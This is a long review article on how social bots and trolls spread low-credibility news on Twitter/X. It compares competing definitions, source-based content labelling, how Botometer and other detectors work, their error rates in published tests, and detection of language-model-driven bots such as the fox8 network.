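# Social bots and trolls as spreaders of low-credibility content: the evidence, its errors and the differences between platforms

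## What counts as a bot, a troll and low-credibility content

A social bot is a social media account that software controls, wholly or in part. A troll, in research on political manipulation, is a person who posts under a false identity for an organised campaign. Researchers have studied for about a decade how much either kind of account spreads unreliable news. Most of the work concerns Twitter (renamed X in July 2023), because it let outsiders collect its data for free for years. The findings conflict, partly because researchers define the terms differently, so two teams can agree on everything an account does and still disagree on whether it is a bot.

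Automated accounts were used in politics before they became a public concern. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, trace one of the first cases to a 2010 special election in Massachusetts, where someone used a small network of automated accounts to smear a candidate on Twitter. Public concern came with the 2016 US presidential election. Congress summoned Facebook and Twitter to testify about foreign manipulation, including advertisements meant to reach American voters. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that paid people to post under invented names, had bought those advertisements. By mid-2018 legislators in California and in the US Senate had proposed making platforms label bots.

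Academic interest grew just as fast. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, found 918 works on Google Scholar that mentioned Botometer, the most popular program for detecting bots. Less than two years later Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, found 1,720.

On Twitter, now X, a retweet rebroadcasts another account's post to the user's own followers, so a few busy accounts can amplify a message, or carry it to more people than it would otherwise reach. A feed is the list of posts that a user sees on opening the app. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the X feed system made public in 2023 gathered about 1,500 candidate posts per request, roughly half from accounts the user followed, and ranked them by the reactions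 it predicted. An API is an interface through which outside software can request a platform's data.

### How much automation makes a bot

Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, collected eighteen academic definitions from 2016 to 2024. All of them include automation, but they have little else in common. Five describe a bot as imitating a person, and four include partly automated accounts. Several make malice part of the definition, which Ng and Carley consider a mistake because the same program can push propaganda or post public health updates. Their own definition covers any automated account that handles content or forms and breaks relationships, for whatever purpose.

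Researchers still disagree about whether partially automated accounts count as bots. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, include accounts that are "totally or partially automated". Two of them, Yang and Menczer, come from the Indiana University group that built Botometer. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser count only fully automated accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil require that an account, besides being automated, pose as a human user and be run by a malicious operator to manipulate opinion.

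Accounts that mix automated posting with posting by a person are called cyborgs. An early definition from 2010 described a "bot-assisted human or human-assisted bot", but Gorwa and Guilbeault observe that it has never been clear how much assistance an account needs to qualify. A person who schedules tweets with a tool like TweetDeck might count. Ng and Carley reserve the word for people who use a bot to post or collect in bulk. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes a third definition, which covers accounts that a detector classes as bots in some periods and as humans in others, and the three definitions won't necessarily select the same accounts.

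Accounts that combine automation with human control are not a small category. *Social Bots* (2017) argued that the cheapest way to run a bot was to automate its behaviour and have people write its content. Language models have since changed those costs, but much of the classic research predates that change.

### Four hard cases

A news agency account that posts every headline automatically deceives nobody, but both Cresci and colleagues and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser would class it as a bot because no person posts by hand. Gallwitz and Kreil list the verified Reuters account among Botometer's mistakes. Cresci and colleagues object that the mistake is labelling newswire feeds as human, because it is unfair to test a detector of automation against a definition based on something other than automation. That seems right, but it also means that a study can report many "bots" without having found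 any deception.

Under the broad definition, a politician who uses a program to copy her Facebook posts to Twitter runs a bot, but Rauchfleisch and Kaiser say that this sort of automation should not be confused with bots. They found one such case after Botometer's makers suggested that some politicians whom the program scored as bots might really be using automation. To check, they looked at all 27 of the politicians' accounts that Botometer had wrongly flagged at a strict cut-off. One belonged to a woman who had linked her Facebook and Twitter accounts, and most of the others had been inactive.

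The choice of definition affects only about one account in 27, and another sample gives a similar result. Gallwitz and Kreil inspected 121 accounts that an earlier study of vaccine tweets had counted as bots, and found some automation in five, among them a hospital doctor who used a posting service and a Dutch feed of research jobs. Those five are bots under the definition Cresci and colleagues use, but Gallwitz and Kreil consider none of them a social bot. The other 116 showed no sign of automation, so if the inspection was sound, they are not bots under anybody's definition. It may not have been sound, since people are poor at spotting automation from outside, and Cresci and colleagues complain that Gallwitz and Kreil labelled accounts without a published rubric and changed their criteria along the way. Even so, different definitions cannot explain a gap of 116 accounts.

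A volunteer who retweets 300 times a day by hand, under her own name, is neither a bot nor a troll, but a crude rule based on activity would flag her, such as the well-known criterion of 50 tweets a day from researchers at Oxford. In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (2024), Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg identified 2,107 registered US voters who accounted for 80% of the fake news that a panel of 664,391 voters shared during the 2020 election. These people appeared to share by hand; Swire-Thompson says in heise online's *X/Twitter* that they "literally sit in front of their computers and press retweet". Such accounts are usually called superspreaders, the few accounts responsible for a large share of the links to unreliable sites. In *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* (2022), DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues found pundits,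 media outlets and influencers among the most prolific.

Small differences in the volunteer's habits would change how she is classified. Gorwa and Guilbeault describe how some supporters in the 2017 British general election let software post for a campaign from their real profiles. *Puppets or partners?* describes "cyborg propaganda", in which verified people post by hand but an AI system supplies the words. Because no account in such a campaign is automated, a definition based only on the account would not flag it.

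The last case is a paid employee with ten false identities. If he types every post himself, he is a troll rather than a bot, however much he deceives, because no software is involved. Gorwa and Guilbeault prefer to call his accounts sockpuppets, because "troll" has an older meaning. *Studying Fake News via Network Analysis* (2018) uses the word in that older sense, for a real user who sets out to disrupt a community and provoke an emotional response. Usage outside research is looser still. Some Polish speakers treat "troll" and "bot" as interchangeable, and American and British journalists did much the same with "Russian bots" after 2016.

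Two broader terms cover accounts run by programs, people or a mixture of both. An inauthentic account is any account that misrepresents who runs it. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is Meta's term for groups of accounts that work together while deceiving others about who they are. It would include the employee's ten accounts if they worked together, but not a club of fans who openly agree to retweet one another, because the fans aren't deceiving anyone.

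| Case | Bot if any automation counts | Bot if only full automation counts | Bot if it must also pose as a person and manipulate | Inauthentic account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News agency's automatic headline feed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Politician's copied Facebook posts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Volunteer, 300 retweets a day by hand | No | No | No | No |
| Employee with ten false identities | No | No | No | Yes |

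The only deceptive operator in the table is not a bot under any of the definitions. A perfect detector of automated Twitter accounts would therefore flag Reuters but not him.

"Bot" has also become an insult. *You are a Bot!* (2023) traced such accusations between Twitter users back to the platform's early years and warned researchers not to treat them as evidence of automation when training or testing detectors. Gorwa and Guilbeault noted that some regimes had begun to label dissidents as bots or trolls.

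### Labelling content by its source

Almost all large studies identify unreliable news by website, without checking individual articles. Researchers take a list of websites that fact-checkers or raters consider untrustworthy, called low-credibility sources, and label every post that links to one of them as low-credibility content. The label depends on the site, whatever the individual article says.

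Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, give two reasons for judging content by its site instead of checking each article. They argue that low-credibility sites have the intent and the procedures to mislead, and that there were too many articles to check. The 120 sites they tracked published 389,569 articles in ten and a half months, and 13.6 million tweets linked to them. Li and Gao add that when a post first enters people's feeds, the site behind it already has a reputation, but there is no verdict yet on the post's claim.

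Lists of low-credibility sites have become more systematic over time. Shao and colleagues merged a dozen lists from news organisations, fact-checkers and experts. *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* (2018) relied on classifications by communications scholars. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) uses NewsGuard, a company whose trained journalists score sites on nine criteria. Li and Gao use Iffy+, which combines several lists of misinformation sites with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check.

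The obvious source of error in classifying articles by their site is that low-credibility sites also publish true stories. Shao and colleagues drew two samples of 50 articles from the sites they studied, and two team members judged each article. They could verify fewer than 15% in both samples. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not mean that 85% of the articles were false, because the rest included satire and claims that nobody could settle. The method also misses false stories in respected newspapers, and it does not distinguish users who link to a hoax because they believe it from those who link to it to mock it.

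Satire is hard to classify. The 120 sites included *The Onion*, which publishes openly invented news. Shao and colleagues kept satire in because many dubious sites call themselves satirical and because widely shared satire is sometimes mistaken for news. As a check, they repeated the analysis with a stricter set of 65 sites, each named on at least three of the original lists. *The Onion* was on seven lists, so it remained in this set. Removing *The Onion* made no difference to their analyses of the most viral articles, which is better evidence than the stricter set that satire did not drive the result.

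Raters disagree about partisan outlets in ways that more checking will not settle. Breitbart, on the American right, and Occupy Democrats, on the left, each appeared on exactly three lists and so also entered the stricter set. *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (2025) reports interviews with experts on remedies for misinformation, one of whom recalled that a Facebook fact-checking effort had selected Breitbart as a trustworthy source. The paper concludes from the interviews that there is no objective way to classify sources. Raters do agree more than that conclusion suggests. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.81 between NewsGuard's ratings and those of Media Bias/Fact Check. That is high, but it leaves about a third of the variation in one set of ratings unexplained by the other, and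 raters who agree can share a bias.

The method's largest gap may be that it gives no label to false claims made in plain text or in screenshots. Of the 40.3 million election tweets that Li and Gao analysed, fewer than one in ten contained a link, and only 2.2% linked to a site on either their low-credibility or their high-credibility list.

### Accounts, posts, views and effects

A claim like "bots spread fake news" can refer to any of four quantities, and people often cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

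Prevalence is the share of accounts that are bots. Shao and colleagues drew a random sample of Twitter accounts that had posted at least one link to a low-credibility site. Botometer could score 915 of them, and 54 (6%) scored above the cut-off for bots. This share equals prevalence only if the number of accounts Botometer wrongly flagged equals the number of bots it missed. It also describes accounts that post such links, not Twitter as a whole.

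The share of posts is a separate measure. The same 54 accounts sent 3,587 of the sample's 11,656 tweets with low-credibility links, or 31%. Both percentages describe this small group correctly, so a headline writer can choose the one that better supports the story. Emilio Ferrara's survey *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) sensibly lists the two in separate columns.

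Exposure is the appearance of a post in somebody's feed, whether or not that person reads it. The number of posts is a poor measure of exposure because audiences vary so much in size. In Li and Gao's data the median tweet appeared 17 times, while the mean, which a few hits pull upward, was 2,108. The hospital doctor with the posting service had 11 followers after a year of automated tweeting. Among nearly 19,000 original tweets with a credibility label, the average low-credibility tweet appeared about a third as often as the average high-credibility one. A group that sends 31% of the posts might therefore account for far less than 31% of the views, or for more if popular users pass its posts on.

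The fourth quantity, and the hardest to measure, is whether seeing a post changes what anyone believes, shares or votes for. Shao and colleagues say that claims that fake news can influence elections are hard to prove. Cresci and colleagues defend bot research against its critics, but concede that the field has focused almost entirely on detecting bots and describing their behaviour, and has largely not measured their impact.

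## How bot detection works

Most counts of bots come from software, because nobody can inspect millions of accounts by hand. *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2023) describes the earliest detectors as simple rules. They flagged accounts that posted very often, followed far more people than followed them, were new or repeated themselves. Bot operators learned to evade these rules, which also flagged very active human users. Researchers then turned to supervised machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from accounts already labelled as bots or humans.

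Indiana University released Botometer, which works this way, in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot, and new versions in May 2016, May 2018 and September 2020, according to *An Analysis of Socialbots Activity and Influence in Modern Japanese Social Media* (2023). Anyone with a Twitter account could check a name on its website, and researchers could submit long lists. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, counted 251 million queries about 99 million accounts in the service's logs from September 2020 to June 2023. Of the 219,414 requesters, 4,280 submitted more than 500 queries on at least one day, and they made 97.5% of all queries.

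### One account, step by step

Botometer first collects an account's 200 most recent tweets and recent tweets by others that mention it (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022, *Botometer 101*). For a volunteer who retweets 300 times a day by hand, 200 tweets cover sixteen hours, while for an occasional user they might cover years.

Botometer then converts this material into more than 1,000 numbers, called features, in six classes:

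- **Profile:** the age of the account, the length of its screen name, whether it still has the default picture.
- **Friends:** profile data on the account's contacts.
- **Network:** who retweets and mentions whom.
- **Timing:** for example, how much the gaps between tweets vary.
- **Content and language:** for example, the number of nouns, verbs and adjectives.
- **Sentiment:** the emotional tone of the tweets.

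The last two classes make sense only for English. For other languages, Botometer offers a second score that leaves out the language-based features, and the researcher has to know which score to use.

The features go into a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts accounts through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the account follows ten times as many people as follow it. It then labels the account "bot" or "human", depending on which label was more common among the training accounts with the same answers. The trees differ because the program builds each from a random part of the training data. The raw bot score is the share of trees that label the account "bot", so if 70 out of 100 trees do so for the volunteer, she scores 0.7.

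A score of 0.7 means only that an account resembles the labelled bots more closely than an account that scores 0.3. It does not mean that there is a 70% chance that the account is a bot, or that software writes 70% of its posts. The website switched to a scale from 0 to 5 because so many users misread the score as a probability.

Version 3 also introduced calibration, which converts the raw score into something closer to a probability. *Social Bots: Detection and Challenges*, a handbook chapter by Botometer's developers, describes the method, known as Platt scaling. It fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of accounts whose labels are known:

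calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × raw score + b))

The program chooses a and b so that, as nearly as possible, 70% of the training accounts with a calibrated score of 0.7 are bots. Calibration keeps accounts in the same order, so it makes scores easier to interpret without making the detector better at separating bots from humans.

Sources differ on whether version 4 kept Platt scaling. The handbook chapter includes it in its description of that version. Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020), who designed version 4, used it in their experiments but report in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* that they left it out of the public service because the scores already matched the labels well.

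### From a score to a probability

Even a calibrated score is a probability only for a population with the same mix of bots and humans as the training data. Bots make up 59% of the accounts in version 4's training sets, but in 2017 the developers estimated that they made up 9–15% of accounts on Twitter as a whole.

To correct for this, version 3 added a second number, the "complete automation probability". It applies Bayes' rule, which combines the evidence about one account with the share of bots in the population:

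P(bot | S) = 0.15 × P(S | bot) / [0.15 × P(S | bot) + 0.85 × P(S | human)]

S is the account's bot score. P(S | bot) is how common that score is among bots, and P(S | human) is how common it is among humans. The developers estimated both by fitting smooth curves to the scores of their labelled accounts. The 0.15 is the assumed share of accounts that are bots, which is the top of the developers' own range.

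If the volunteer's score is ten times as common among bots as among humans, the formula gives a probability of 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.85), or 64%, that the account is a bot. That figure assumes that 15% of accounts are bots. It would be 91% with an assumed prevalence of 50%, and 34% with 5%. To reach 90% under the 15% assumption, the score would have to be 51 times as common among bots. The result depends heavily on the assumed prevalence, and a researcher studying one hashtag, or people who share links to unreliable sites, has no particular reason to expect 15% of those accounts to be bots.

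Yang and colleagues define the number slightly differently, as the probability that an account with a given score or a higher one is automated. In their example, a raw score of 0.96 corresponds to 90%, so a researcher who counts every account scoring 0.96 or higher as a bot will mislabel one in ten of them. They call this a false positive rate of 10%, but the term usually means the share of humans whom a detector flags, which can be much smaller. If a detector flags 100 accounts, ten of them human, in a population that includes 850 humans, the false positive rate in the usual sense is 10 in 850, or about 1.2%.

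### Version 4's specialised classifiers

A single forest often misses kinds of bots that were not in its training data. When Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues trained forests on one collection of accounts and tested them on another, humans still mostly got low scores, but so did many bots. Human accounts were similar across collections, while the features that distinguished bots from humans depended on what the bots were built to do. The most useful feature for detecting traditional spam bots was their use of adjectives, because these bots advertise products. For bots that promoted or attacked political candidates, it was the emotional tone of their tweets, and for fake followers, it was the ratio of accounts followed to followers.

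Version 4 therefore combines a general forest with six specialised ones. Five of these cover fake followers, spammers, self-declared bots, financial bots and "astroturf", meaning hyperactive political accounts that simulate popular support. The sixth covers all other bots. Each specialised forest is trained on one class of bots and an equal number of human accounts.

To score the volunteer, Botometer runs all seven forests. It subtracts the general forest's score from 1 to measure how human she looks, then compares the result with the six specialised scores. The forest behind the highest number supplies the final score. For example, if the general forest scores her 0.3, her "human" score is 0.7. If the highest specialised score is 0.8, from the astroturf forest, her final score is 0.8. If no specialised score is above 0.7, her final score is 0.3.

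This rule pushes scores towards the two ends of the scale, and in tests on mostly unfamiliar accounts it doubled the average share of bots that the program found. Developers can also add a forest for a new type of bot without retraining the others. The drawback is that a person now has six chances to be mistaken for a bot. Precision rose in the same tests, so the extra chances did no obvious harm there, but they could still be a problem for unusually active campaigners.

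Together with version 4, the developers released BotometerLite, which uses only profile data and is somewhat less accurate than the full program. Under Twitter's limits, the full program could check at most 43,200 accounts a day per access key, while BotometerLite could check about 8.6 million. BotometerLite can also score old data, because every downloaded tweet includes a copy of the author's profile from the time of download.

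### Where the labels come from

All of this depends on the training accounts being labelled correctly. Yang and colleagues list fourteen sets of accounts used to train version 4, which contain 37,575 bots and 26,442 humans in total.

| Basis of the labels | Bots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection by people (seven sets) | 2,882 | 11,087 |
| Known spam bots | 17,882 | 0 |
| Signs of coordination in posts about stocks | 7,102 | 6,174 |
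| A mixture of methods (one set) | 7,049 | 2,764 |
| Fake followers bought from vendors | 1,087 | 0 |
| Politicians as humans, plus known bots | 875 | 499 |
| Bots that declare themselves | 698 | 0 |
| Celebrities | 0 | 5,918 |

Nearly half the bots come from one collection of spam accounts. The two sets of political bots together contain 567 accounts, or 1.5% of the total, although much research using Botometer is about politics.

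Some of the labels in the training data are assumptions. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues objected when Rauchfleisch and Kaiser counted all politicians as human in their test of version 3, but then added the same politicians, labelled as human, to the training data for version 4.

Labels also go out of date. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues looked into 332 accounts labeled human that version 3 had scored as human and version 4 as bots. They inspected 50 and found that most no longer fit the label. Some had been inactive for years, some now spread spam, and outside applications controlled others. Three quarters of the 332 came from one old dataset, which the developers then dropped.

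There is no agreed definition of a bot against which to check a human annotator's labels. People are also quick to suspect their political opponents. Botometer's website let users label an account and explain why, and Elmas found that people who chose "bot" or "cyborg" cited political content, which is not evidence of automation, as well as posting rates and coordination. Elmas also cites research showing that Twitter users increasingly call others bots to discredit them in political arguments. Trained annotators may be more careful than these users, but if they share the bias, a detector trained on their labels will learn it too. Testing the detector against labels from the same annotators would not reveal the problem, because those labels would contain the same bias.

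### Connections, groups and language

Botometer mostly examines one account at a time. Network methods rely more on an account's connections. The older ones assume that fake accounts link mainly to other fake accounts, since few real people follow fake accounts. They start from accounts already known to be real or fake and pass trust or suspicion scores along the links to other accounts.

Graph neural networks learn such patterns from examples. Each account starts as a list of numbers, often drawn from its profile and posts. The program combines each account's numbers with those of its neighbours, the accounts it is connected to. A second round adds information from the neighbours' neighbours. The program then uses the resulting numbers to classify the account as a bot or a human. One such program, BotRGCN, handles different kinds of relationship separately, so following someone can count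 differently from being followed by them.

*Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* (Ran, Xiao and Xu, 2025) uses a method that is easier to interpret. It counts the small patterns that an account forms with two others. There are 30 such patterns based on who follows whom, and 114 when each neighbour is also labelled as a bot or human. Bayes' rule then turns the counts into the probability that the account is a bot, on the simplifying assumption that each pattern is independent evidence. However, the method needs labels for the neighbours as well.

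Network methods also need data on whole networks, which are slow to collect. One widely used dataset, TwiBot-22, covers one million Twitter users and the links between them. Veit and Lones (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection*, explain that the makers of TwiBot-22 labelled the accounts by combining eight hand-crafted labels with the output of seven existing classifiers. A new detector that does well on TwiBot-22 may therefore have partly learned to match the output of older detectors.

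Group methods compare accounts with one another, because a bot that looks normal by itself may stand out when seen alongside other bots in its group. A researcher chooses a measure of similarity, such as posting at the same moments, retweeting the same tweets or sharing the same links, and uses it to sort accounts into clusters. One version, inspired by DNA, writes each account's history as a string of letters, such as P for a post, R for a retweet and C for a comment. A very long sequence shared by several accounts can be a sign that they run the same script, because unrelated accounts are unlikely to have one in common.

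These methods measure coordination, so they need no labelled bots and can find trolls as well as bots. For example, they might detect the employee with ten false identities if his accounts all shared the same links. But a cluster of similar accounts does not prove automation or deception, since a club of fans could form one too. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, add that every study defines similarity in its own way, so a method that is very precise in one case may not generalise to others.

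A third family of methods uses language models. Veit and Lones compared two types. Encoder models such as BERT convert an account's text into numbers, which a classifier trained on labelled accounts uses to predict whether the account is a bot. Decoder models, the kind behind chatbots, receive a description of the account and generate an answer. The encoders did clearly better, and the decoders sometimes gave no usable answer. Veit and Lones used small decoder models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their comparison is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

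### Text written by language models

Language models also help the people who run bots. In 2023 Yang and Menczer found a group of Twitter bots that apparently used ChatGPT. They found it because the operator had carelessly let the bots post the stock sentence ChatGPT uses to refuse some requests. Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it. In a sample of 100, 76 seemed to be people sharing ChatGPT's output. Some of the others kept linking to the same three dubious websites, and by following those links Yang and Menczer identified 1,140 accounts, which they named "fox8" after one of the sites.

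The accounts promoted cryptocurrency, used stolen selfies and posted a believable mixture of original tweets, replies and retweets. Botometer missed nearly all of them when the threshold was set at the midpoint of its scale. Yang and Menczer say that even experts could not have identified such accounts one by one. Many of Botometer's features describe profiles and behaviour, so better text only partly explains why it missed them.

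Programs that detect AI-written text did not reliably identify bots. GPTZero gave nearly all the text a score close to zero. A classifier from OpenAI looked more promising when Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's tweets, but the same procedure flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly sampled Twitter accounts. The researchers inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Short tweets such as "thank you" and "amen", which both scored above 60 out of 100, caused many of the errors.

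The connections between the accounts were much more revealing. On average, a fox8 account followed about 13 others in the group. Two fox8 accounts were also about twelve times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group whose members had posted the same phrase. Yang and Menczer argue that group methods could use these signals, but they did not run one on a mixed set of accounts.

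Language models should therefore most weaken methods that compare the wording of posts, because a model can phrase one message in many ways. Network methods that also use profiles and text lose some of their information, but new wording does not hide shared links, matching posting schedules or a closed circle of followers. Operators can disguise those too, but accounts that never act together are less useful to a campaign.

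Detectors of AI-written text have also improved. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* that earlier detectors had learned from unrealistic examples, such as human posts that a model had reworded. They took 73,521 messages by real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages and had language models write what each user might have posted at the same point in the conversation. The models received a description of the user and, in half the cases, five similar discussions the user had joined. The researchers then trained detectors on the pairs of real and AI-written messages.

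They measured success by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI-written message a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Their best detector reached 0.97 on new messages of the same kind. On single posts from a dataset that mixes fox8 with human accounts, their detectors scored at most 0.72, while the older ones scored only 0.54 to 0.62.

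Averaging over all of an account's posts raised the best result on the fox8 dataset to 0.99, and twenty posts per account were enough to reach about 0.97. A single post is weak evidence, but the errors partly cancel out over many posts. These results are much better than those Yang and Menczer had in 2023.

Trokhymovych and colleagues are rightly cautious about the result. The fox8 bots used an early ChatGPT and are in the dataset because their posts revealed that they were bots. The dataset's human posts were written years before ChatGPT, so the two groups also differ in period and probably in topic. In the researchers' own data, text was harder to detect when it came from the larger of their two models or from models that had been given the user's earlier discussions. Stronger models than either are now available.

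Detecting AI-written text is also different from detecting bots. A person who asks a chatbot to polish her posts is not a bot, and a bot that only retweets writes no text for a detector to analyse. Retweeting is one of the main ways bots could amplify unreliable news, so even a perfect text detector would miss some of the activity researchers want to measure.

### Botometer since 2023

Botometer needed fresh data from Twitter, so live scoring ended when the platform restricted access. Elmas, who left out bulk users, counted a record 79,621 checks in January 2023, about 520 a day in June and none by early July. The service returned in September 2024 as Botometer X, which supplies past scores.

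Botometer X provides archived scores that BotometerLite calculated using data from before June 2023, according to *Botometer X Python API*, the documentation from OSoMe, the Indiana University observatory that runs the service. These scores are not interchangeable with the version 4 scores in earlier studies. The developers had already cautioned in Indiana University's *Botometer V4* announcement that scores from BotometerLite and version 4 are correlated but not the same, because the two programs use different features, algorithms and training data.

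Researchers can still get new scores if they supply their own data, according to Indiana University's catalogue entry *Botometer Pro Api*. Without such data, a researcher who looks up an X account in December 2026 gets a score at least three and a half years old, and an account created after the archived scores were calculated has none.

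## Tests of detectors on known accounts

Researchers test a detector by running it on accounts they have already identified as bots or people, then counting its mistakes. A false positive is a person the detector flags as a bot, and a false negative is a bot it misses.

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, and recall is the share of bots that the detector flags. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which a researcher counts an account as a bot. When the threshold is raised, the detector flags fewer people, which lowers the false positive rate (the share of people flagged) and usually improves precision, but it also misses more bots.

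A ROC curve shows how a detector performs at every threshold by plotting recall against the false positive rate. As the threshold falls, both rates rise from 0, where the detector flags nobody, to 1, where it flags everybody. A good detector's curve climbs steeply at first because it catches most of the bots before it flags many people. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen person, which is 0.5 for guessing.

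Recall is calculated only from the bots and the false positive rate only from the people, so the AUC does not depend on the proportion of bots in a population. Precision does depend on it, and researchers need precision because it is the share of accounts in a "bot" group that are bots.

### An easy test

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser gave version 3 of Botometer a test that it should have passed easily. They used members of the German parliament and the US Congress as the human accounts. The bots were 928 accounts, many of them from Botwiki, an online catalogue of creative bots, and 27 German-language bots. Most of these bot accounts identify themselves as automated, so they also meet Botometer's definition of a bot. The researchers added 2,161 accounts that Botometer's own developers had labelled. A script requested every account's score each night from 3 March to 2 June 2019, which produced 374,724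 valid scores for 4,134 accounts.

They averaged each account's scores over the three months and calculated the AUC, using the version of the score that ignores language:

| Accounts compared | AUC |
|---|---|
| All 4,134 | 0.85 |
| Accounts labelled by Botometer's developers | 0.86 |
| US politicians and the 928 bots | 0.93 |
| German politicians and the 928 bots | 0.77 |
| German politicians and the 27 German bots | 0.76 |

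The developers had reported 0.94, although a baseline model in the same paper reached 0.85. Using the score designed for English raised the overall figure to 0.88 but lowered the figure for German politicians and German bots to about 0.69.

The comparisons with US and German politicians used the same 928 bots, so the gap between 0.93 and 0.77 comes entirely from the politicians. Language is one possible reason. Another is that Botometer may have been trained on the American accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil found that it flagged 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter in April 2018, at a threshold of 0.5, but 0.4% in May 2019. They suspect that the developers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of people. If so, the 0.93 is a poor measure of how well Botometer recognizes people whose accounts were not in its training data.

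Cresci and colleagues object to testing a detector on public figures because social media teams often run their accounts, so errors could be more or less common than on ordinary users' accounts. They are right that nobody should quote 47% as Botometer's general error rate, and the fall to 0.4% supports them. But in May 2019 Gallwitz and Kreil also found that Botometer flagged many people who were not politicians, including 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa, many of whom presumably write their own tweets.

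### From error rates to a list of "bots"

Even with an AUC of 0.85, a detector's precision depends on the threshold a study sets and the population it examines. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled their accounts to simulate 100,000 Twitter users, 15% of them bots, which is the developers' upper estimate. At a threshold of 0.76, which a cautious earlier study of German politics had used, precision was 0.59 and recall 0.20.

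The simulated population contains 15,000 bots and 85,000 people. A recall of 0.20 means Botometer flags 3,000 of the bots and misses 12,000. A precision of 0.59 means those 3,000 bots make up 59% of the accounts it flags, so it flags about 5,085 in total, including about 2,085 people.

Botometer misclassifies only 2.5% of the people (2,085 of 85,000), but two in five of the accounts it labels as bots are people, because people far outnumber bots.

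Suppose that only 5% of the accounts are bots and that the error rates stay the same. Botometer now flags 1,000 of 5,000 bots and about 2,330 of 95,000 people, and its precision falls to 30%. In a test set that is half bots, it would look almost 90% precise:

| Bots among 100,000 accounts | Bots flagged | People flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 1,226 | 89% |
| 15,000 | 3,000 | 2,085 | 59% |
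| 5,000 | 1,000 | 2,330 | 30% |

Many datasets for training and testing detectors contain roughly as many bots as people, so a detector's published precision can be far higher than its precision on Twitter.

The results were worse for the German politicians. When 15% of the accounts were bots, precision was 0.24 and recall 0.10, so about three quarters of the flagged accounts belonged to members of parliament. Botometer's "complete automation probability", which corrects for the assumed share of bots, did not solve the problem either. Its precision over all the accounts was about 0.55 and its recall 0.29 at a threshold of 0.25, which another research team had used.

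Scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27.2% of the 928 bots scored above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on another, as did 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the American ones. A single unusual day is enough to include an account in these percentages, so they are higher than the rate at which two studies would disagree about an account. But most studies score each account only once, which isn't enough to show whether that score was typical.

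Cresci and colleagues recommend reporting how automated each account appears to be on a continuous scale, which avoids thresholds. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser looked at whole distributions of scores and advise against using them to measure how many bots a sample contains, because samples with the same mix of bots and people produced differently shaped distributions.

### Inspecting the flagged accounts

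Researchers rarely study politicians or bots made by hobbyists, so Gallwitz and Kreil also checked individual accounts that Botometer had flagged in realistic settings. In May 2019 they used Botometer to score 521,991 followers of seven German political parties, and 270,572 got scores above 0.76. They sorted these by score and took every 2,500th, which gave them 109 accounts. They read each account's tweets and conversations, looked for odd timing and checked which apps had sent the tweets.

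Gallwitz and Kreil did not find a single social bot among the flagged accounts. More than a fifth of the accounts had posted only one tweet. One of these belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017 and never received a reply. Gallwitz and Kreil found that any new account with a single tweet got a bot score close to the maximum. Many other flagged accounts had been inactive for months or years.

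Cresci and colleagues reply that this test applies the wrong definition, because it counts accounts as human even when they cross-post through other software. Gallwitz and Kreil describe eight such accounts in this sample. One belonged to a local party branch that often shared its Facebook and Instagram posts, another had posted a couple of Instagram links, and six had sent at least one tweet through a game app. Counting all eight as bots would raise Botometer's precision from zero to 7%.

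The reply also criticises Gallwitz and Kreil for ignoring suspended accounts in some analyses and treating them as human in others. This is a more serious weakness, because a platform that removes malicious bots leaves fewer of them in the sample. Their other sample, of accounts that tweeted about vaccines, shows how much this could matter. They drew 132 flagged accounts, dropped 11 that no longer existed, and found five harmless automated accounts among the rest. If all 11 had been bots, the sample would have contained 16 bots, or 12%, and Botometer would still have been wrong about seven accounts in eight.

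Neither correction helps if the inspectors failed to recognise bots. Cresci and colleagues want several people to label accounts independently. Other researchers have reached similar results, however. Gallwitz and Kreil cite two teams, He and colleagues and Poddar and colleagues, who checked Botometer's output in studies of tweets about COVID-19. A later example is *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people respond to fake news. It checked every account in its sample that scored above 0.4, because accounts that share fake news on Twitter are so active that they might have been bots.

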